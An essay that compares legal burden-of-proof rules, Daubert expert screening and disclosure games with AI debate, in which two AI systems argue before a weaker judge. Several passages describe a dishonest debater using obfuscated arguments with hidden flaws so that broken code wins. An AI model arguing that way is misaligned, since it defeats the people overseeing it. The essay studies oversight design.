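# Burden-of-proof rules that refuse credit to claims which cannot be checked

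## What a burden of proof is, and what an AI debate is

A burden of proof is a rule that determines which side loses if a dispute stays unsettled. Every trial has one, and regulators and scientists use their own versions. Some related but stricter rules, which we can call "refusal rules", give no credit to a claim that fails a stated test of checkability, even if the claim is true. A court applies one when it refuses to hear second-hand testimony, some of which will be accurate.

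People who design *AI debate* now face a similar choice. AI debate is a method of training or overseeing AI systems in which two of them argue before a weaker judge, who decides which one gets the reward. Some of the arguments will be impossible for anyone to check, but the judge still has to pick a winner.

### Who loses when a question stays open

Unlike a historian, a court cannot leave a question open for good, because something happens either way. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, gives the example of a child at risk, who must either leave the family home or stay in it. If the judge refused to choose, the child would stay, so refusing would also be a decision. The dictionary definition in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* (2019) covers questions on which there is no evidence and questions whose answer is "simply too difficult to find". Uncheckable claims create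 the second situation, because the judge may have a great deal to read but no way to tell whether it is right.

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" for two different duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence that a reasonable judge or jury could find in your favor. A party that fails to meet it can lose immediately, through a dismissal or a directed verdict (a ruling that takes the question away from the jury), as FindLaw's *Burden Of Production* notes. The party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end of the trial. The burden of production can shift back and forth as each side makes a showing that calls for a reply, while the burden of persuasion ordinarily stays with the party that had it at the start. The Massachusetts judge Lemuel Shaw distinguished the two in 1833. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of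 Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) recounts the decades of confusion that followed before "burden of proof" came to mean the burden of persuasion.

The effect is easiest to see in a tie. In the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, argued that their Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan and should pay for a private school. An administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side asking for relief.

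*Greenwich Collieries* concerned the opposite kind of rule, the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker who claimed disability benefits won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, had won black lung benefits under it. The Court struck the rule down because a federal statute put the burden of proof on whoever sought the award.

In *Schaffer* the Court added that very few cases end in a true tie, which suggests that the burden of persuasion rarely decides the outcome. That is plausible when the judge can read and compare both sides' evidence, but there is less reason to expect ties to be rare when the judge cannot assess the central argument at all.

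### How sure the judge must be

A *standard of proof* sets how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it. The default in American civil cases is a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning "more likely than not". In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed that this default applies when an employer claims a worker is exempt from overtime laws. Courts require the more demanding *clear and convincing evidence* only when a statute or the Constitution calls for it, or in a few cases where the government takes unusually drastic action against someone, such as revoking their citizenship. Criminal courts require proof *beyond a reasonable doubt*. Ross gives the example of a sometimes unreliable friend who has promised to meet you for a beer at seven. You may think it more likely than not that the friend will come and still have reasonable doubts, so the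 same evidence can be enough in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

Judges can go wrong in two ways under any of these standards. A *false acceptance* credits a false claim, as when a court convicts an innocent person. A *false rejection* refuses credit to a true claim, as when a court acquits a guilty person. With the same evidence, a higher standard means fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Ross compares choosing a standard to choosing a net for a fisherman who can sell only red snapper. A coarser net catches fewer unwanted fish but lets more snappers escape.

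How high the standard of proof should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Decision theorists can convert that ratio into a threshold for conviction of roughly 90 percent confidence. In an ordinary suit over money, neither mistake is clearly worse, and in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court described the two sides as sharing the risk of error about equally.

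In *Addington*, a Texas jury had committed Frank Addington indefinitely to a mental hospital, and he argued that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Court found that standard too high for the subject and required clear and convincing evidence instead. Psychiatric diagnosis rests largely on a clinician's impressions, and the justices doubted that a state could ever prove to the criminal standard that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. Jurors who applied that standard faithfully might have to turn away many patients in desperate need of care. Requiring it would have worked much like a refusal rule, because a standard that no available evidence can meet rejects true claims along with false ones.

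### What a judge can do with an uncheckable claim

When nobody can check a claim, a judge can give it less weight, exclude it, or decide the question against whoever made it. These responses are easy to confuse, so a numerical example helps distinguish them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* gives an example in which the culprit and the defendant both have type A blood, as does half of the suspect population. A match is certain if the defendant is guilty and has a probability of one half if not, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2:1 in favor of guilt. To extend this example, suppose that nobody can inspect the laboratory, and the judge thinks there is an even chance that it would have reported a match whatever the blood showed. An innocent defendant would then face a reported match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, so the ratio falls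 to 1:0.75, or 4:3, and the report still supports guilt, but less strongly. If the judge excludes the report, the ratio becomes 1:1, as though the report did not exist, and the prosecution may still win on other evidence. If the judge instead decides the question against the prosecution because its report cannot be checked, the other evidence no longer matters.

Hearsay is the usual example of exclusion. People rely on second-hand reports all the time, but a court generally will not let a witness repeat what an absent person said in order to prove that it is true. The court excludes the report without weighing it, even though it may well be reliable. A party whose only evidence is hearsay can therefore lose, because it has nothing left to meet the burden of production.

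"Uncheckable" covers different situations too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the paper that introduced AI debate, happen to supply an example of each:

- If someone tosses a coin and never reveals it, there is no useful way to debate whether it landed heads. For everyone who has to judge, the claim is uncheckable in principle.
- Anyone with a computer can test whether a given number is prime. To count the primes below 2^100 that way, one would have to test about 10^30 numbers, so a claim about the total is uncheckable at reasonable cost.
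- A specialist could check a proof that runs to thousands of pages. A judge who has never studied that field of mathematics could not, so the proof is uncheckable by this particular judge.

A refusal rule that doesn't account for these differences can penalize people for the judge's limitations. The philosophy paper *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* separates a duty to have enough evidence for one's view from a duty to provide it to others in a discussion. The person who wrote the long proof may have full support for the claim but be unable to provide it to this judge, while someone who guesses at the hidden coin has no support to provide.

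### How AI debate works

Developers can reward an AI system automatically when its program passes a test or its calculation comes out right, but much work has no such test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social science project. The agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one, though its instructions may never mention this requirement. Even an expert would have trouble judging the finished product directly.

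Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions like these. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the debater who said the most useful true things, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Unlike advocates at a trial, the debaters are not assigned sides, so both may give the same answer. When they disagree, the *honest debater* argues for the correct answer and the *dishonest debater* argues for a wrong one. A debater may also say that the question is too hard, but must convince the judge that ignorance is justified, because debate would be useless if that plea always worked. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

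*Decomposition* lets a weak judge referee strong debaters. A debater splits a claim into subclaims that together settle it, and the splitting repeats until the judge can check each piece. Suppose the debate is again about how many primes there are below 2^100. Alice, one of the debaters, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts is false, and her opponent Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 100 halvings they are arguing about one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

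Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under ideal play, a debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, computations that stay manageable as the question grows) settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. A judge who inspects answers without a debate can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. But the theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs that power because he has to know the true counts to say which half is wrong.

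In their one small experiment, a program acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images if the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, and on 74.4 percent if the liar could keep changing its answer. The debaters could choose pixels but not falsify them, so the judge never had to assess a statement it had no reason to trust.

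Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game with people, in which the judge cannot see a photograph and must decide whether it shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob does not use his pixel to prove her wrong, the judge takes that as an admission that she is right. This puts the burden of proof on the challenger, because a claim stands if nobody answers it. This is sensible as long as lies are easy to refute.

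*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate might go over a large change to a piece of software. One AI system writes the change and defends it, and another attacks it as a code reviewer would. The reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value on one input. The coding AI traces the function on that input and maintains that the value is right. The reviewing AI then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (a collection of ready-made code), saying that the library doesn't behave as the coding AI claims. The coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewing AI replies that the production system runs a version that differs from the documentation. A human judge can quickly look up which version is running without reading or understanding the rest of the change.

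All of this depends on the reviewing AI knowing which step to attack. A dishonest debater can construct an *obfuscated argument*, which supports a false conclusion and contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. The reviewing AI may then know that the code is broken but be unable to identify the faulty step in the argument.

If the judge lets unanswered claims stand, the coding AI wins with broken code. The judge could instead put the burden of proof on the coding AI and penalize it when its argument is hard to check, but this risks rejecting sound code that is merely hard to check. May the judge do that, and could an honest debater still win?

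## When it pays to disbelieve a claim that comes without checkable evidence

A debate judge who rejects every argument that is too hard to check will sometimes reject sound code. Whether the rule is still worth using depends on how bad that mistake is compared with accepting flawed code, and on how often an honest debater could have produced something the judge can check. Honest debaters may manage this more often once they know the judge requires it.

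### The acceptance threshold

Suppose a judge thinks that a claim is true with probability p. Accepting it does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × (cost of a false acceptance). Rejecting it does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × (cost of a false rejection). These costs are equal at the threshold

p* = cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection),

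and the judge should accept the claim if p is higher than p*.

If both mistakes are equally bad, p* is 0.5, which matches "more likely than not". If a false acceptance is ten times as bad as a false rejection, p* is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is the source of the roughly 90 percent threshold for Blackstone's ratio. If a false rejection is ten times as bad as a false acceptance, the judge should accept anything with a probability above 0.09.

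The threshold p* depends only on how harmful one kind of error is relative to the other. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Kaplow (2012) points out that high stakes in a criminal trial make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions. Doubling both harms leaves p* unchanged, so high stakes alone don't justify the criminal standard of proof, though lawyers often defend it that way. Kaplow also considers doctors who set thresholds the way courts do. They might operate on anyone who was more likely than not to have a disease, or let ten sick patients go untreated to spare one healthy patient from surgery. Sensible doctors instead weigh how much the treatment helps people who have the disease against how much it hurts people who don't, much as a drug regulator does.

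The simplest argument for a refusal rule follows from the threshold p*. If the proportion of true claims among those that fail a checkability test is below p*, and the judge cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, the judge does best to reject them all.

### What people do when they know the rule

This calculation takes the claims in front of the judge as given. Kaplow argues that a burden of proof should also depend on how it changes what people do beforehand, because they decide how to act partly by considering how a court would treat them.

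In Kaplow's basic model, some people have a chance to do something harmful, and others have a chance to do something harmless that looks similar. If courts accept weaker evidence of wrongdoing, they punish more people of both kinds. This deters some harmful acts, but it also chills some harmless ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit.

Suppose relaxing the standard of proof raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, since those who would have gained less were already deterred and those who would gain more will still go ahead. If each act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 per deterred act, the harm avoided minus the roughly 105 the wrongdoer would have gained. Suppose the same change raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from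 10 to 12. People who would have gained about 11 from that act now avoid it, and society loses about 11 each time. Courts should keep relaxing the standard until the next small step would lose as much by discouraging harmless acts as it would gain by deterring harmful ones.

That point depends on how many people are close to changing their minds, which has little to do with how likely any particular defendant is to be guilty. The best standard can therefore be far stricter or far laxer than "more likely than not". A very strict standard makes sense if the harmful acts do little damage and are hard to deter, while many people would give up useful activities for fear of a mistaken verdict. A lax standard is better if the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and there is little useful activity to discourage.

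The accuracy of a court's verdicts is therefore also a poor guide to whether its rules work. Kaplow imagines a city where the police ticket parked cars at random, whether or not the driver has paid the meter, and a court decides each ticket by flipping a coin. Paying doesn't make a fine any less likely, so nobody pays. Everyone the court fines is therefore guilty, even though the system deters nobody. Conversely, if a court deters almost all wrongdoing, nearly everyone who comes before it is innocent, so a large share of its few findings of guilt may be mistakes.

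The simple threshold still works when a decision affects only what happens next, as in Kaplow's examples, such as licensing, zoning and merger approvals. A judge deciding whether to deploy one piece of code is in roughly that position. But if the verdict is also a training reward, the debaters will adapt to whatever the judge accepts. Refusing credit to hard-to-check arguments could then discourage obfuscated ones, but it could also discourage sound ones.

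### Why silence unravels

Economists have studied the deterrent effect of disbelief in *persuasion games*, in which someone with a stake in a decision chooses what to tell the person making it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that a skeptical enough listener can get the whole truth out of a self-interested speaker.

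The speaker in Milgrom's version is a salesperson who earns more commission when the buyer buys more. The salesperson can hide facts about the product but can't lie about them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.

Suppose an inspector has scored every used car from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and every seller has a certificate showing their car's score. Buyers might begin by assuming that a car whose seller shows no certificate is an average car, a 3.

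1. Sellers whose cars scored 4 or 5 then show their certificates, because silence would make their cars look worse than they are.
2. The silent sellers now have cars that scored 1, 2 or 3. Buyers realize this and treat a silent seller's car as a 2, so sellers with a 3 show their certificates.
3. Only cars that scored 1 or 2 are left, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show their certificates as well.
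4. The only sellers with nothing to gain from showing a certificate are those whose cars scored 1.

Buyers could skip these steps and assume from the start that a car without a certificate is a 1. Every seller with a better car would then have a reason to prove it, so the assumption would turn out to be correct. The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a seller says only that the car scored "at least 3", buyers should treat it as a 3, because a seller with a 4 would have said so.

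Milgrom's proof covers every way a seller might shade a report. A seller can always reveal everything, and so will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the facts justify. A rational buyer is right on average, so the buyer's opinion can be too high for some products only if it is too low for others. Since it is never too low, it is never too high either, and the buyer ends up with all the information that matters to the purchase.

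The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Sellers can't lie, and showing evidence costs them nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the evidence. Milgrom notes that buyers must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Buyers know what the seller wants them to believe, and they draw the skeptical conclusion when the seller is silent.

More recent work relaxes the ban on lying. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a speaker who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the listener is still as skeptical as possible and still learns everything the speaker discovered. *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification* (Silva, 2024) studies a listener who can check statements only against an imperfect signal of what the speaker knows. Whether it helps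 to hear the speaker at all depends on how that signal relates to the speaker's information.

Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a listener who thinks strategically and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want may not need competition, but that competition is generally not enough for a listener who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. The second finding is discouraging for AI debate, because the judge is weaker than the debaters by design and may not know which facts to ask for.

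### When an honest party has nothing to show

The assumption that everyone has evidence is especially doubtful. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts, even when doing so would not affect the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information to disclose, and investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news.

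Suppose that companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that half of all managers have no forecast and no way to prove that they lack one. If investors assumed the worst and valued every silent manager's company at 0, they would badly undervalue companies without forecasts, which are worth 50 on average. In equilibrium, investors value a silent manager's company at about 41. Managers with forecasts above 41 publish them, and those with worse forecasts stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from managers who have nothing to publish. If only one manager in ten lacks a forecast, the value investors assign to silent managers' companies drops to about 24. It approaches 0, the value under full unraveling, only as managers without forecasts become very rare.

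A judge deciding whether to believe unsupported claims faces the same problem. Suppose that half of all claims are true, that honest sides can produce support that passes the judge's check for 80 percent of the true claims, and that dishonest sides can do so for 5 percent of the false ones. The table compares this case with a harder subject, where honest sides can support only 20 percent of the true claims.

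| Out of 1,000 claims | Honest sides can support 80% | Honest sides can support 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True, with support | 400 | 100 |
| True, without support | 100 | 400 |
| False, with support | 25 | 25 |
| False, without support | 475 | 475 |
| Probability that a claim without support is true | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Probability that a claim with support is true | 0.94 | 0.80 |

On the easier subject, an unsupported claim is true with probability 100/575, or about 0.17, so a judge who considers accepting a false claim as bad as rejecting a true one should reject it. Ignoring the claim, as a court does with hearsay, would be too generous, because the judge would still think it had an even chance of being true. The lack of support is evidence against the claim when an honest side could usually have provided some.

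On the harder subject the figure is 400/875, or about 0.46. Rejecting unsupported claims is still slightly better if the two mistakes are equally bad, but it means rejecting 400 of the 500 true claims to avoid accepting 475 false ones. If a false rejection is just one and a half times as bad as a false acceptance, p* falls to 0.4, and the judge should accept unsupported claims on the harder subject while still rejecting them on the easier one.

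If accepting a false claim is ten times as bad as rejecting a true one, the judge should accept a claim only if it has at least a 0.91 probability of being true. On the easier subject, claims with support have a probability of 0.94, so the judge can accept them. On the harder subject, their probability is only 0.80, so the judge would have to reject every claim, supported or not. Dishonest sides fake support equally rarely on both subjects, but honest sides produce so little support on the harder one that fakes make up a fifth of the total.

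These percentages can change in response to the rule, as we would expect from Kaplow's argument. If honest sides on the harder subject can gather better evidence once they know the judge demands it, their 20 percent may rise toward 80. If they can't, they may stop making those claims. If all 400 honest sides without support stay away, the judge sees 600 claims and gets only 25 wrong, an error rate of about 4 percent. The judge's record would look excellent, but it would not show which true claims honest debaters had been unable to support.

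### When the judge can check only part of the evidence

A judge may also have too little time to check everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts about a product. The seller shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. If a seller shows three test results out of twenty and the lowest is an 8, the buyer concludes that none of the other seventeen is above 8. This is less harsh than assuming the worst about all seventeen, because even a seller with an excellent product could not have shown them.

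Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out what rule a listener with limited time should adopt. In one of their examples, a worker's performance in each of two previous jobs is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An employer wants to hire the worker only if the average is at least 1/2, but has time to interview only one of the former employers.

An employer who ignores what the worker says, calls the first former employer and requires a score of 1/2 makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the worker choose whom to call doesn't help if the required score stays at 1/2, because workers will point to their better job. The employer no longer turns away anyone who deserves the position, but hires so many undeserving workers that the error rate is again a quarter. If the employer raises the required score to 2/3, the error rate falls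 to one sixth. A third of the remaining errors are rejections of workers with two decent scores, such as 0.6 and 0.6. The rest are hires of workers who don't deserve the position, such as someone with 0.7 and 0.1.

Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule can err less than one sixth of the time. Suppose one worker scored 0.6 in both jobs, another scored 0.6 and 0.3, and a third scored 0.3 and 0.6. Only the first deserves the job. But whichever former employer confirms the first worker's 0.6, one of the other two could have offered the same confirmation. Any rule must therefore either turn away the deserving worker or let in at least one of the others. If the employer decides partly by chance, the probabilities of error for the three workers still add up to at least 1. Half of all possible workers can be sorted into such groups of three with no overlap, so any rule gets at least a third of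 that half wrong, which is one sixth of all workers.

The best rule can look arbitrary. In an example from *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), five facts are each equally likely to support the speaker or not, and the listener wants to agree only if at least three do. The speaker has time to show only two. A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in the 10 of 32 possible cases where exactly two facts support the speaker. If the facts are numbered and the listener insists on two neighboring ones, the errors fall to 5. They fall to 4 if the listener puts the first three facts in one group and the last two in another, and asks for two from the same group. Any three supporting facts include two from the same group, so the listener never rejects a speaker who is right.

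Sometimes the judge should choose at random what to check. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one of them. Suppose each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with all 100 combinations equally likely. Hearing one account reveals nothing about whether the other matches it. But the judge can ask the lawyer to state both accounts, then flip a coin to decide which witness to question. If the witnesses actually agree, the lawyer has to misstate at least one account, and the judge will catch the lie at least half the time. This rule averages 5 errors over the 100 combinations, while any rule that doesn't use chance produces at least 9.

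If the lawyer claims instead that the two accounts match, Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best rule is to reject the claim every time without questioning anyone. The judge is then wrong in the 10 combinations where the accounts do match. Checking one witness at random would produce 45 errors, because the claim is false in 90 combinations and a lawyer making a false claim would get away with it half the time. This pure refusal rule works because true claims of this kind are rare and a partial check can't reliably tell them from false ones.

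In AI debate, the opponent, rather than a coin flip, chooses which part of an argument the judge will check. An opponent who knows where the lie is does much better than a coin flip. But if the argument is obfuscated, the opponent can do little more than guess, and a single random check of a thousand-step argument with one flaw would miss the flaw 999 times out of 1,000.

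## Excluding expert testimony whose method has not been tested

Jurors often hear experts whose reasoning they cannot check. If one toxicologist says that a chemical causes cancer and another says that it doesn't, few jurors could work through the studies to find out who is right. In American federal courts, a judge therefore examines the expert's method first. If the party calling the expert can't show that the method is reliable, the jury never hears the opinion, even if it is correct. Lawyers have argued for a century about which test this refusal rule should use.

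### From general acceptance to testing

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., in the early 1920s, wanted an expert to testify that he had passed an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) an appeals court agreed, because the technique had not yet gained "general acceptance" among specialists in its field. A judge who applies the Frye test only has to find out what the relevant specialists think of a method, not evaluate the science. The test can therefore exclude a good method because it is new, or admit a bad one because everyone who practices it believes in it.

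The U.S. Supreme Court replaced the Frye test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that both mothers had taken. An expert for Merrell Dow, the manufacturer, had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that Bendectin caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to harmful substances, and unpublished reanalyses of the earlier human data. The lower courts applied the Frye test, excluded this testimony and ruled for the company without a trial.

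The Supreme Court found no general acceptance requirement in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which had taken effect in 1975. It told judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case, and suggested some questions to ask:

- Can the theory or technique be tested, and has anyone tested it?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
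- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

None of these factors is decisive by itself. The justices noted, for instance, that some sound ideas are too new or too specialized to have been published. They acknowledged that judges would sometimes keep juries from hearing genuine insights, but accepted this because scientists can keep revising their conclusions, while a court has to settle a dispute quickly and for good. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that judges would have to become amateur scientists.

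The families had defeated the Frye test, but they still lost. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, Judge Alex Kozinski also asked whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. The families' experts had not, and after years of litigation none of them had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal.

Kozinski also asked whether the testimony, if the jury believed it, could meet the standard of proof. Suppose a limb defect affects 10 in every 10,000 babies normally and 15 in every 10,000 whose mothers took a drug. The drug then accounts for 5 of the 15 cases, so without other information about a particular child, it probably wasn't the cause. If the drug multiplies the risk by R, it accounts for (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed children, which is more than half only if R is greater than 2. None of the families' statistical experts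 claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk.

The exclusion very probably kept a false claim from being accepted. Facing lawsuits, Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin in 1983, but in 2013 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved the same combination of ingredients for morning sickness under a new name.

### From the data to the opinion

An expert can cite respectable studies for a conclusion they don't support. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked for years, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. His experts cited studies of infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs, but the mice had developed a different kind of tumor. They also cited a study of workers at an Italian factory, but the researchers had been unwilling to say that PCBs had caused the deaths they observed. The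 Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and need not accept the expert's word that the two are connected.

The Court also held that appeals courts should overturn these rulings only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same expert, and both rulings may stand.

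*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended judges' duty to screen expert testimony to cover experts who rely on experience rather than science. A tire on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, killing a passenger. The family's tire expert, Dennis Carlson, attributed such a failure to a manufacturing defect unless the tire showed at least two of four signs of misuse. The tire was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures. Carlson saw some of the signs of misuse but thought them too slight to count, and he couldn't say whether the tire had traveled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony, noting the lack of evidence that other tire experts used his two-sign test. The Court let judges choose which of the *Daubert* questions suit a given kind of expertise.

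### Who has to show that the method works

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that an expert's testimony help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

For years, many judges let juries hear testimony that might not have met these conditions and left the jurors to decide how much it was worth. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1987 that whoever offers evidence must show by a preponderance of the evidence that it is admissible, but the rules did not mention this standard. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Jesse Furman (2026), a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, gives this confusion as a reason for the 2023 amendment to Rule 702. The amended rule expressly requires the party calling the expert to show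 that the testimony "more likely than not" meets all four conditions.

The preponderance standard applies twice, first when the judge decides whether the method is probably reliable, and later when the jury decides whether the claim is probably true. Expert testimony can pass the first test even if its conclusion is wrong. But if nobody knows how well a method works, the judge has no basis for finding it reliable, so the party offering the testimony fails to meet its burden and cannot use it.

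### What changed after Daubert

The RAND Corporation study *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision* (Dixon and Gill, 2001) examined 399 opinions by federal trial judges from 1980 to 1999. After 1993, judges looked more closely at reliability and excluded a larger share of the scientific testimony that parties challenged. Successful requests for *summary judgment* (a ruling that ends a case without a trial) roughly doubled in these disputes, and about 90 percent of them went against plaintiffs. Later in the 1990s, the exclusion rate fell. Dixon and Gill suggested that parties had adapted by offering better evidence or not calling weak experts.

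The sample covers only challenges that led a judge to write an opinion, so it doesn't measure how often judges exclude experts overall. But surveys by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, also found an increase. In 1991, 25 percent of judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in their most recent civil trial with experts, and by 1998 the figure was 41 percent.

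Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, asked whether the new test itself made the difference. Some states had kept the Frye test while others had adopted Daubert. Defendants sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. If defendants expect Daubert to protect them better than Frye, they should move cases more often from Frye states, and less often once a state adopts Daubert. Cheng and Yoon compared New York, which kept Frye, with Connecticut, which switched in 1997, and then extended the analysis to other states. They found no evidence that the choice of test affected how often defendants moved their cases.

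These results are compatible. Cheng and Yoon suggested that the Supreme Court had made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, including those who still applied the Frye test. But their measure is indirect, and defendants also choose federal courts for their juries, judges and procedures, which could hide a modest effect of the evidence rules. Neither study measured how much of the excluded testimony was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether judges prevented more false acceptances than they caused false rejections.

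### Untested methods in criminal trials

Judges have been more lenient with prosecutors' experts than with the experts of people suing for money. If a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal, they should be stricter with prosecutors' experts instead.

Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, reviewed published decisions from the years around Daubert. In federal civil cases, defendants made nearly 90 percent of the challenges to experts' reliability and won about two thirds of them. Criminal defendants who challenged the prosecution's experts at trial won less than 10 percent of the time. They did no better on appeal, where the prosecution prevailed in 61 of 67 cases over its experts, and only one of its 6 losses resulted in a reversed conviction. Defendants also lost 44 of another 54 appeals in which they challenged a trial judge's exclusion of their own expert.

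These figures don't prove that judges apply the rule unequally, because the challenges may have differed in merit. Many criminal defendants also can't afford an expert to explain what is wrong with the prosecution's method, and appeals courts rarely overturn trial judges on any question of evidence. But the quality of the prosecution's science doesn't convincingly explain the figures.

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed methods for matching crime scene evidence to a suspect. Many of these methods depend on an examiner's judgment, whose steps nobody can inspect. PCAST therefore proposed testing examiners as "black boxes", by giving them many samples whose true source is known and counting their mistakes. PCAST would not call such a method valid without these studies, however experienced or confident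 its practitioners were.

Few methods passed. PCAST accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple mixtures. It also accepted fingerprint comparison, but warned that false matches could be far more common than jurors were likely to expect, as common as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. For firearms, where examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases, it found only one properly designed study. When examiners in that study compared items from different guns, they gave a definite answer in 1,443 cases and wrongly declared a match in 22 of them, or about 1 in 66. They declined to decide in another 735. PCAST wanted at least one more such study before it would call the method valid.

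Bite mark analysis did worst, as examiners couldn't even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. In an earlier FBI check of hair comparisons, DNA tests showed that 11 percent of the hairs examiners had found indistinguishable came from different people.

Courts had admitted all these methods for years, often because earlier courts had. Many judges did not insist on answers to the Daubert questions, which would have exposed the methods' weaknesses. The PCAST report did not end this practice, and Loretta Lynch, then Attorney General, declined to adopt its recommendations. Some courts have since set limits. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled that a firearms examiner should not have told a jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun, though the examiner could have testified that the marks were consistent with it.

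### When the science is sound but incomplete

Critics of Daubert make the opposite complaint about civil cases, that judges exclude careful scientists because the research is unfinished. This can happen when a judge considers each piece of evidence separately and rejects each as inconclusive. Suppose three independent studies each produce a result that is three times as likely if a chemical is harmful as if it is not. If the chance of harm was even beforehand, any one study raises it to 75 percent. All three together multiply the odds by 27, which raises the chance to about 96 percent. A judge who required 90 percent confidence from each study would exclude all three.

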